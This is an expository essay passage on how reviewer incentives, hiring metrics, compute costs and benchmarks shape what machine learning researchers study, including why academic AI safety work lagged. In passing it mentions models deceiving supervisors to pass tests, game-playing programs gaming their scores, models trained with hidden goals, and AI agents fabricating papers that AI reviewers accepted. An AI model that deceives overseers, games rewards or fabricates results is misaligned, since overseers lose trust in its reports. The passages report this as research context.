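Employers can easily count a student's accepted papers and see whether those papers report record scores, but they find it much harder to measure how important the student's problem is. The theory then implies that the more weight employers put on the count, the less attention students will give to importance. The theory fits research imperfectly, because a paper on an unmeasured problem also adds to the count if a conference accepts it. Its author still gets some reward, though a less certain one, so the pull toward benchmarks should be weaker than in the two-task model.

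Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer can also fix the problem by changing the contract. No single university can do this for research, because even if it ignored paper counts in its own hiring, its students would still apply for jobs at many others that use them. Another of their remedies seems more practical. They show that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with weaker bonuses for the second. A university or funder could similarly create posts for building new tests, with a secure salary that doesn't depend on the number of papers.

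Some evidence suggests that new researchers follow career rewards. Jurgens studied people who entered language research with at least three first-author papers. The share who published mostly at general machine learning conferences instead of language conferences rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024, and the shift remained after he allowed for where their advisers published. He estimates that a paper at a general conference gets 75–118% more citations than a similar one at a language conference. However, these newcomers were unusually productive, and they were choosing where to publish, which is a smaller step than choosing a different problem.

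### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model chooses how to measure work and then sticks to it, whereas reviewers may change how they judge papers as the papers change. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this with a mathematical game in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers are likely to reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and shortcuts, such as relying on presentation or on whether the experiments have the standard structure.

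Let y be the share of reviews that use shortcuts. The advantage of acceptance-oriented research over exploratory research, from the author's point of view, is

α + βy.

The first term, α, is the advantage when every reviewer is careful. It consists of the effort the author saves by doing easier work, plus or minus any difference in the chance of acceptance. The second term, β, is how much the advantage grows when every reviewer uses shortcuts instead.

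For example, let an accepted paper be worth 1 to its author, and suppose acceptance-oriented work saves 0.15 in effort. Careful reviewers accept it 20 percentage points less often than exploratory work, and reviewers who use shortcuts accept it 15 points more often. These numbers are invented too. Then α = 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 and β = 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. The advantage is zero at

y* = −α/β = 0.05/0.35,

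or about 14%. If more than one review in seven uses shortcuts, acceptance-oriented research pays better, even though most reviewers are still careful and prefer the other kind. Liu and colleagues' own illustration has α = −0.1 and β = 0.4, which puts the threshold at 25%.

Reviewers also have a threshold, past which shortcuts become their better choice. Liu and colleagues assume that acceptance-oriented research adds to the reviewing load, either because authors submit more papers or because the papers take longer to check. A heavier load makes shortcuts more tempting. In their illustration, reviewers pass the threshold once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented research.

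The game then has two stable outcomes. Either all authors explore and all reviewers are careful, or all authors aim for acceptance and all reviewers use shortcuts. Nobody gains by changing alone, since an author who explores faces reviewers who don't reward it, and a reviewer who takes more care still has the same heavy load. If only one of the two thresholds has been crossed, the result depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster.

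Both outcomes in the illustration have the same acceptance rate, so counting published papers would not be enough to tell which one a field was in. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the shortcut outcome produces 40% less value. But the 60% is an assumption, and nothing in the game makes acceptance-oriented papers worse. When Liu and colleagues instead assume they are 20% more valuable, the shortcut outcome is better.

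AI systems that write papers quickly could eliminate the good outcome. Suppose an author can produce two acceptance-oriented papers in the time one exploratory paper takes. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones. The work of producing a paper reduces the author's payoff by 0.1 if it is acceptance-oriented and 0.2 if it is exploratory. Two acceptance-oriented papers then yield 2 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.70, while one exploratory paper yields 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. The author does better with acceptance-oriented work even if every reviewer is careful.

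This calculation assumes that reviewers' incentives stay the same, but they could also change if papers become easier to produce. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that AI agents had fabricated without running any experiments. Benchmarked research is probably among the easiest kinds to automate, because a program can run a method, read the score and try again without a person judging the result.

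A conference could get out of the shortcut outcome by paying for independent careful reviews. These reviews would have to decide the outcome of more than 75% of submissions in the illustration, and more than 86% with the invented values above. A large enough reward for careful reviewing would also work, and it could end once enough authors and reviewers had changed their habits.

Liu and colleagues model acceptance-oriented work in general, so applying their game to benchmarked problems is an interpretation, and it fits some papers much better than others. A student who adds a small change to a known method because reviewers will like the results table is doing acceptance-oriented research, but a student who uses ImageNet because it is the best test of an unusual idea is not. The game is also theoretical, and nobody has estimated α or β for a real conference, so the 14% and 25% figures don't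 show how many shortcuts machine learning can tolerate.

### Reasons to choose a new problem

A popular benchmark attracts rivals. Li and colleagues counted about 309,000 people posting computer science preprints in 2025, up from about 156,000 in 2021. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said that, as the field grows, someone else is increasingly likely to publish an obvious idea first. In the worked example, though, rivals would have to ruin about two-thirds of the student's projects on the benchmarked problem before the chance of at least one paper fell to 49%, the chance on the unmeasured problem.

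A benchmark that a student chooses in the first year may also lose researchers' interest by the fourth. One interviewee recalled that researchers spent about 20 years improving their scores at labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, but now "solve" most new benchmarks within a few years or even months. Because each project is short, the student can move to another benchmark, but will know less about it than about the old one.

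A new problem or dataset can make its creator well known, and it may last longer than a new method. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that machine learning regularly goes through upheavals that make most existing techniques useless, while datasets survive. Doctoral students can create lasting datasets, as David Aha did with the UCI repository. But a student doesn't need a new problem to be widely cited. One researcher joked to Gururaja and colleagues that his most cited papers were the ones that merely applied a known method to another task.

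How evaluators treat novelty also matters, and the best experiment on this comes from medicine. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. They had 142 researchers each score 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, on a ten-point scale. The researchers didn't know who had written the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

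The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and other features of the proposal. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty. Without the adjustments, the difference was only about a quarter of a point and could have been chance. The result also comes from a subset of 689 scores. Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign evaluators but not novelty, and they accept that very novel proposals may really have had worse prospects.

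Their evidence on expertise is stronger because it rests on the random assignment. Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own field, with a difference of roughly a point between the closest and most distant pairs of evaluator and proposal. Experts may notice more flaws. If the same is true of machine learning, a paper on a popular benchmark will often go to reviewers who know the benchmark's weaknesses, while a paper on a new problem will go to more lenient outsiders. This would offset part of the penalty for novelty.

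Grant proposals contain plans and few results, so reviewers of finished papers may behave differently. The pattern still suggests that a student should be careful about how new a problem looks. A new test of something reviewers already recognise, such as how accurately a classifier labels blurred images, might benefit from its novelty. A student who proposed to measure how well systems more capable than any that existed could be supervised would have been much more likely to be penalised for novelty.

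## How does limited computing power affect what academics study?

A student who chooses a benchmarked problem often saves money as well as time. For CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each photograph 32 pixels square, the data and the scores of many earlier methods are free, so the student needs only enough computing power to train the new method. On a problem without a benchmark, the student must also run every other method in the comparison, because nobody has published their scores on that problem.

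Other benchmarks are too expensive for most academics. If the top scores all come from very large models, a student with a good idea and a small model can't set a record. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that because the field rewards records so heavily, unequal resources become a "gatekeeper" to publication. Academics then have a reason to move to problems where new ideas still help more than larger models. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that image classification was popular partly because new ideas could still raise scores there, whereas progress in language depended more on making models bigger.

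A shortage of computing power therefore pushes academics toward cheap problems. Some of these have benchmarks and some don't.

### What academics have to work with

Most machine learning runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions how many GPUs they could use for a project. The typical answer was four for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting computers online, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at 3 out of 5 or lower. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for a turn, and another said waits grew much longer before deadlines.

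Khandelwal and colleagues found their respondents through Twitter, academic Slack channels and word of mouth, so people with a grievance may have been more willing to respond. But Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reached the same figure from published work. They studied papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that researchers adapt to many tasks, at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

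Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs used. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with survey responses from their first authors, and 46% of these authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. Some of the difference probably came from experiments left out of the papers, including failed ones, which a student would also need GPUs to run.

Some academics could do more with their hardware than they think. Pre-training is the expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge general collection of text or images. Pre-training Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters (learned adjustable numbers), originally took three days on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s, a common type of data-centre GPU, could train the same model in 41 days with default settings, or 18 with the best combination of known efficiency techniques.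 They extrapolated from a few training steps, so a real run might face other delays. Only 17% of respondents to their survey pre-trained models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Mistakes can last longer when few groups have the computing power to check a result. Researchers first attributed the success of CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, to its training objective. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, about three years passed before more careful experiments showed that the objective contributed less than they had thought.

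### The gap between universities and companies

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable machine learning models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing power for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers built 81% of them. A model could count as notable by achieving a state-of-the-art result, so these figures partly reflect that setting records had come to require a lot of computing power. However, the study excluded models that were notable only for being widely used, whose inclusion would have favoured companies.

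The decline has continued. In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of notable models and academia produced none, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), which takes its figures partly from the research group Epoch AI. In 2025, companies produced more than 90%, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026).

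The gap is much smaller for ordinary papers. Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with company authors at NeurIPS 2021 reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and company papers on foundation models. Pre-training studies used significantly more GPUs than other work, but they made up only 13% of the papers. Academics led 4,851 of the papers, and company researchers led 1,425. Although most academics can't build the largest models, many can study models that others have built.

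Some evidence suggests that limited computing power has led academics to change subjects. Besiroglu and colleagues counted words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in 25 subfields from 2012 to 2021. A 10% rise in these words went with a 1.73% fall in the share of a subfield's papers that came from purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. This doesn't prove that costs drove academics out. Companies may have moved into profitable subjects and recruited academics there as co-authors, which would reduce the purely academic share even if no academic avoided the subject.

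Academics also turned to models that companies gave away. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or closely related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. These researchers avoided the cost of pre-training, but they were studying a model that Google had chosen.

More hardware seems to bring only slightly more influence. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from papers at three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. In the first four years, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the reported computing capability but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjustment for topic, conference, year and team size, papers with ten times the capability ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations.

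The number of GPUs used for a paper doesn't seem to determine whether it is accepted. Hao and colleagues compared accepted ICLR papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn ones. The accepted papers used more GPUs on average, but the distributions of GPU use were very similar.

Both comparisons leave out the projects that academics never attempted. If a student drops an idea because it needs a hundred GPUs, no paper records the decision. Chen and colleagues found more powerful hardware in papers on AI agents and language modelling than in papers on syntax or sentiment analysis. This is consistent with academics who have few GPUs choosing topics that need less computing, but it could also arise simply because some topics need more computing than others.

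### Public computers

Some universities have much more computing power than others. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities had increased their presence at the main AI conferences since 2012, when neural networks became popular, while other universities had fallen behind.

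Governments have tried to help by giving academics access to supercomputers. Britain's AI Research Resource began with two machines and £250 million, and 43 universities have run 414 projects on it, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). An official evaluation concluded that the machines had met demand so far, but that there were early signs of a shortage. The pilot of the American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run the permanent version. The centre will mainly coordinate computers that other organisations provide, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*.

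Public computing resources don't automatically reach the researchers with the least computing power. Allen and Taufer report that, from 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

Even the richest universities have far too little computing power to build a leading model. Harvard's Kempner Institute has about 1,100 GPUs, one of the strongest clusters in academia, and the university may spend $25 million on a second cluster of about the same size, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts the requirement for a leading model in 2025 at more than 100,000 GPUs. The two Harvard clusters together would have about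 2% of that number.

### What an experiment costs

Khandelwal and colleagues report that reserving a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000, or $1.86 per GPU per hour. The table uses this 2024 price to estimate the cost of four experiments. The time for Pythia-1B is Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate, and the other times are assumptions.

| Experiment | GPUs | Hours | Cost |
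|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small classifier on CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.5 | $1 |
| Evaluate a very large open model | 16 | 10 | $300 |
| Pre-train Pythia-1B | 4 | 432 | $3,200 |
| Fine-tune a very large open model | 200 | 24 | $8,900 |

The very large model has a trillion parameters, a size that the largest freely downloadable models reached in 2025. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An A100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, which means two eight-GPU machines. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The standard method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also stores the planned change to each parameter and a record of earlier changes. That comes to about 16,000 gigabytes, which would fill 200 A100s and leave no room for the training examples.

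A student could train 300 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for less than it costs to evaluate the large model once. Khandelwal and colleagues also list a $1,300 desktop GPU with just under a quarter of the A100's nominal speed. It could train all 300 classifiers in about a month. Fine-tuning the large model once uses as many GPU-hours as training 9,600 classifiers, and cheaper GPUs would not change that ratio. The difference grows when reviewers ask for extra experiments.

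Even with enough money, some academics may have nowhere on campus to run a model too large for one machine. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents could not spread one job over several machines at their institution.

A student can cut costs by fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters or by choosing a smaller model. A model with 7 billion parameters fits on one A100 GPU, and a ten-hour evaluation of it costs about $19. The student can also pay a company to run the model. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens (word fragments), 10,000 questions at 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. Testing AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, costs more. If each task takes a million tokens, 1,000 tasks would cost $10,000 at the same price.

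### Studying safety without the right model

A small model is a good substitute only if it behaves like the large one. To study whether a model will deceive its supervisor to pass a test, a researcher needs a model that can recognise that it has a supervisor and write a believable lie. The models that a university could train before 2021 did these things badly or not at all, so the researcher would have had little to measure. Some safety problems did appear in small systems that a university could easily afford to study. For example, programs that learned to play simple video games sometimes found ways to score points without playing as intended.

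More capable models existed, but their developers controlled them. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 but did not release its weights, the parameters it learned in training. Besiroglu and colleagues describe GPT-3 as an example of structured access, in which a developer lets approved outsiders use a model under restrictions. A researcher with this access could send GPT-3 text and measure how often its replies were false, but could not examine what happened inside the model when it produced them.

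Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have removed much of this obstacle. Meta's open-weight LLaMA models were the most common choice in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied. With access to the parameters, a safety researcher can record a model's internal activity while it lies, or train it to pursue a hidden goal and then test whether others can detect that goal. Both experiments are possible on a few GPUs if the model is small enough.

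Paid access has made it easier to test how leading closed models behave. American science and energy agencies have begun to let researchers pay for this access with their grants, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025). Chen and colleagues expect inequality between researchers to depend increasingly on research budgets and on what companies let researchers see, as well as on who owns GPUs.

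Academics still can't normally look inside the leading closed models or examine their training data. They also can't retrain a leading model with one thing changed, which would be the most direct way to find out what causes a dangerous behaviour. Even a small version of this experiment is slow because it needs at least two training runs, one with the change and one without. Based on estimates by Khandelwal and colleagues, a student with four A100s would need 36 days for two runs of Pythia-1B and 340 days for two runs of Pythia-6.9B. Both models might still be too weak to show the behaviour.

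David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. But some company employees reported having little more access than academics.

### Theory needs no GPUs

A shortage of computing power cannot be the whole reason academics neglected safety, because parts of the subject need none. A philosopher can analyse what it means for a machine to share human goals, and a mathematician can prove theorems about an idealised learner. A few academics did take up such questions. Transformer mentions a 2003 philosophy paper by Nick Bostrom of Oxford and the centre that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. But cheaper GPUs would not have persuaded most academics, who dismissed the subject as fringe until recently, according to Transformer.

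The lack of suitable models could have put people off theory as well, because a theory about highly capable AI is hard to check without a highly capable system to test it on. This probably explains why some of the early work looked speculative to outsiders, but not why so few theorists tried, since machine learning conferences regularly publish theorems with no large experiments behind them.

The timing also counts against hardware as the main obstacle. Allen and Taufer report that the computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, so academics have fallen further behind. Yet interest in safety has grown in university departments. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls it a "super, super hot topic" there. Access to other people's models improved over the same years, which could explain some of the growth. But attitudes to AI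 risk also changed, so the timing alone can't show how much of the growth came from access.

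## Have these incentives narrowed what the field studies?

Reviewers, employers and hardware costs can make benchmarked problems the safer choice without much changing what the field studies, because many researchers would have picked such problems anyway. The claim that these incentives have narrowed the field needs evidence that researchers now work on a smaller range of things and that the incentives are the reason. The range of datasets and methods seems to have shrunk. There is much less evidence about the range of problems, and the best evidence that incentives cause narrowing comes from outside machine learning.

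### How authors justify their papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined which qualities authors present as desirable in their work. They took the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated by hand more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions.

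Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalisation to new cases in 89%, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. In 68% of the papers there was no mention of any societal need the work might serve, and only two of the 100 mentioned that it might do harm.

These figures are consistent with a field that rewards measured results, but they describe how authors argue, not which problems they choose. Someone who invented a way to supervise AI systems would also want to show that it performs well. The sample also probably overrepresents benchmark work. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because such papers both reflect and shape what the field values, but a paper that sets a record on a popular benchmark also collects citations from later papers that compare their methods with it.

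*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with a much larger sample of 226,600 abstracts, published from 2013 to 2022 in 86 journals and conferences. The researchers labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used lists of words that signal each value to find the same values in the rest. In AI subfields such as computer vision, authors stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. In older subfields such as computer architecture and operating systems, authors stressed efficiency and performance, so an emphasis on performance isn't unique to machine learning.

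Over the decade, authors in AI subfields put more emphasis on seven of the ten values. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the field's values are narrowing, although authors may simply have become better at advertising their work. Word lists are also a crude way to measure values. When Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling on the papers in their sample, it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those expressed more subtly.

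### Fewer datasets and fewer methods

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch et al., 2021) tracked the datasets that machine learning researchers used from 2015 to 2020. Researchers working on the same task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets, and they often used datasets built for other tasks. Across the field, use was concentrated on datasets from a few elite institutions.

Publication incentives would produce this pattern, since reviewers can most easily interpret a score on the dataset that everyone else uses. Usefulness would also produce it, because a dataset becomes more valuable for comparison as more people report results on it, and some datasets are better than their rivals. Someone could separate the two explanations by checking how long researchers keep using a dataset after others have exposed serious faults in it.

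A community can also settle on one dataset for its task while the number of tasks keeps growing. The complaint that benchmarks narrow the range of problems studied is older. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) cites Pat Langley, who edited the field's first journal, for the view that the UCI repository drew too much effort into classification and regression (sorting examples into categories and predicting a number) at the expense of other problems. In 1992 Jaime Carbonell, then editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, complained that researchers measured accuracy on the standard UCI datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Editors see many papers, so their impressions deserve some weight, but neither complaint rests on a count of neglected problems.

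*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives the most ambitious account. Koch and Peterson use "epistemic monoculture" to mean a field in which nearly everyone follows one approach and judges it by one standard. They interviewed 45 researchers, officials and executives, read archives going back to the 1950s, and analysed about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched these papers for keywords from five approaches to AI, and estimated how fast papers on each approach appeared and when that rate changed.

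Papers on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013, the year after Krizhevsky's team won the ImageNet competition. The number of papers on other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the total shrank as the field grew quickly.

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks contributed to this by making predictive accuracy the only quality that counted. If researchers need a record score to publish, the safest plan is to make a small change to the method that holds the record. Other qualities then go unreported. Machine learning papers used to include learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced them. A later version of the argument, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds a feedback loop. Large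 neural networks do best on accuracy, and because they are hard to understand, researchers have little besides the score to judge them by.

But Koch and Peterson's history shows that benchmarks alone didn't produce a monoculture. For 25 years after DARPA's competitions began in 1987, the most popular approach kept changing. Support vector machines replaced decision trees as the favorite in the mid-1990s, and Bayesian methods became a rival to support vector machines in the 2000s. Koch and Peterson explain that theory and peer review still mattered in those years, and that small datasets and slow computers kept the rival methods close in accuracy. Around 2012, researchers became able to combine GPUs with datasets as large as ImageNet, which helped neural networks far more than other methods.

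Money from industry pushed in the same direction. According to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the American government spent a little over $6 billion. Among the papers Birhane and colleagues studied, company researchers wrote or co-wrote 24% of those from 2008 and 2009 and 55% of those from 2018 and 2019. Koch and Peterson treat benchmarks, hardware and corporate money as parts of one process and don't estimate how much each contributed. Such an estimate would be hard to make, because Krizhevsky's network beat its rivals by such a margin that researchers would probably have moved toward neural networks under any system of judging papers.

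Also, Koch and Peterson counted methods, not problems. A field that uses deep learning for everything can still study a widening range of questions, including how to supervise an AI system.

### A practice that most researchers dislike

Researchers' concentration on benchmarks needs explaining because most language researchers say they are unhappy with it. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2022. It analyses the answers of 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 who qualified. Of those who took a side, 88% agreed at least weakly that the field focuses too much on optimising performance on benchmarks.

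The survey also asked people to predict how many of their colleagues would agree, and the average prediction was 65%. Respondents made a similar mistake about new problems. A third of them expected the most influential advances of the next ten years to come from formulating problems and designing tasks. That was the most popular answer, but only 12% of respondents predicted that it would be.

Mistakes like these can keep a practice going after most people have turned against it. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic because reviewers seem unlikely to value it. Suppose an author believes that a paper without a benchmark will fail if even one of its three reviewers is content with the field's focus on benchmarks. If 12% of reviewers are content, as the survey suggests, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.88³, or 32%. An author who thinks the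 share is 35% would put the chance at 1 − 0.65³, or 73%. Some authors who would accept a 32% risk will drop the project at 73%. Their colleagues then see fewer papers of this kind and have less reason to correct their own guesses.

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when a norm survives because people who privately reject it think most others accept it. The survey shows only a mild case. A prediction of 65% is still a clear majority, so the typical respondent knew that most colleagues were unhappy too. But knowing this doesn't help an author whose rivals report record scores, or a reviewer with one evening for two papers. The practice could therefore survive even if everyone knew the true figure.

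The design of the question probably exaggerated the gap as well. Respondents chose one of five ranges, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the middle of its range, so the highest possible prediction was 90%. People who had no idea and chose the middle range pulled the average toward 50%. Respondents also underestimated how many colleagues thought NLP had been good for the world by more than 15 points (89% thought so). So part of the 23-point gap on benchmarks probably comes from ordinary caution in guessing.

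The sample had biases. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, where critics of the field may be especially active. But the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for a minority view to reach 88%.

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) found a similar mixture of distrust and use in interviews with eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students, about public leaderboards for large language models. Nearly all of them distrusted the rankings but still treated them as a rough guide. The leaderboards may not have influenced them much, since five had known little or nothing about them beforehand, and seven chose their models mainly on recommendations from people they knew.

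The three NLP researchers felt pressure to compare their work with the state of the art, while the four in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none. This is only a hint, because the sample is so small and one researcher did all the interviewing and coding. If the pattern is real, some people who want to study a problem that has no benchmark can escape the pressure by moving to a neighbouring subfield. Machine learning could then become narrower without computer science as a whole narrowing as much.

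### Evidence of cause from other sciences

The ideal way to test whether benchmarks cause researchers to neglect other problems would be to give benchmarks to a randomly chosen set of problems. Nobody seems to have tried this. Economists have run a comparable experiment on a more general question, whether people explore less when they can already see one fairly good option.

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) begins with a mathematical model. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In the model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. After the first round, everyone learns the value of each project that somebody tried, and in the second round anyone may choose the best one. People who pick the same project each receive its full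 value.

In a hypothetical case with five people and five projects, each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. If nobody knows anything about the projects at the start, each person tries a different one. The chance that at least one of them finds a project worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and each person earns about 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

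Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. An untried project is worth 3.6 on average, so a person who tries one instead gives up 2.4 in the first round. They also have a 20% chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second round, which is worth 1.8 on average. Since that is less than 2.4, a person who cares only about their own earnings takes the 6 twice and finishes with 12. Everyone else reasons the same way, so nobody finds a project worth 15, and all five are worse off than they would have been without the information.

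They end up there because the explorer bears the whole cost of exploring but gets only a fifth of the benefit. Exploring costs 2.4, and the discovery would be worth 1.8 to each of the five people, or 9 in total. A researcher who builds the first good test for an unmeasured problem is in much the same position.

Hoelzemann and colleagues then had 180 people, mostly students, play this game for money in groups of five. The projects were mountains that hid topazes, rubies or diamonds. When the players knew from the start where a ruby was, the share of the other mountains they explored was 39 percentage points lower, and they were 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one. They also earned about 5% less. Showing them a topaz made no difference. This is good causal evidence, because the players didn't choose what they would see.

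The same team looked for the effect in research on the genetic causes of disease. Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol, seemed in 1982 to have a moderate link to the gene APOA1. Scientists followed that lead for years and did not find the real cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, had attracted a similar number of papers, but its early leads were all weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

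Across 3,864 diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak leads. Diseases with moderate leads might differ in other ways, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also made a comparison that relied on chance. Genes that humans share with mice are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to examine them first, and whether those genes turn out to be promising for a particular disease is largely luck. This comparison also suggested that moderate leads make breakthroughs less likely.

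A popular benchmark is a bit like the ruby, because researchers can see that work on it has a fair chance of producing a paper but can't see what an unmeasured problem would yield. Competition weakened the effect on exploration in the experiment. The effect was about half as large when a mountain paid out to at most three players, and it disappeared when a mountain paid only one. Only one paper at a time can hold the record on a crowded benchmark, which should send some researchers elsewhere. But a paper that falls just short of the record may still get published, so the competition is not winner-take-all. The experiment makes it plausible that benchmarks reduce exploration in machine learning, but it doesn't show by how much.

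### What the concentration achieved

In the experiment, players who could see a diamond did best. Their groups' earnings, as a share of the maximum possible, rose by 44.5 percentage points, and exploring further would have been a waste. So the harm from concentrating on deep learning depends on whether it was the best option available, like the diamond, or a lesser one, like the ruby.

Before 2012, researchers widely thought that deep networks needed too much computing power to be practical and lacked theoretical elegance, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025). In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and argues that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark everyone understood. He thinks that without such benchmarks, deep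 learning might have taken many more years to gain acceptance, or might never have gained it.

Something similar had happened in speech recognition. Linguists dismissed hidden Markov models, which estimate statistically what a speaker most probably said, as "dumb engineering". In DARPA's first competition, in 1987, such a model narrowly beat a system built on hand-written rules. A year later, with five more teams taking part, the statistical model won decisively. Koch and Peterson, who tell this story, conclude that the benchmark settled a dispute that years of argument had not. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed gave benchmarks similar credit.

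A preference for theory can also narrow what a field studies. At NeurIPS in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used their speech accepting an award for older work to compare deep learning to alchemy, because so few people understood why it worked. Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, replied that rejecting a better-performing method for lack of a theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light. Before benchmarks, researchers tended to study what they could analyse or what the leading figures admired, and those habits narrowed the field too.

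The success of large neural networks since then makes it hard to argue that the field settled for an inferior approach, at least if accuracy is the goal. Even Koch and Peterson grant that work on commercial tasks has brought AI closer to its founders' aim of general intelligence than free exploration did. Their criticism is that this work produced models that nobody can explain and that need enormous amounts of data and electricity. The victories of 1987 and 2012 were contests between methods on a problem that already had a test, so they are good evidence that benchmarks help researchers choose a method, but not that benchmarks lead them to the most important problems.

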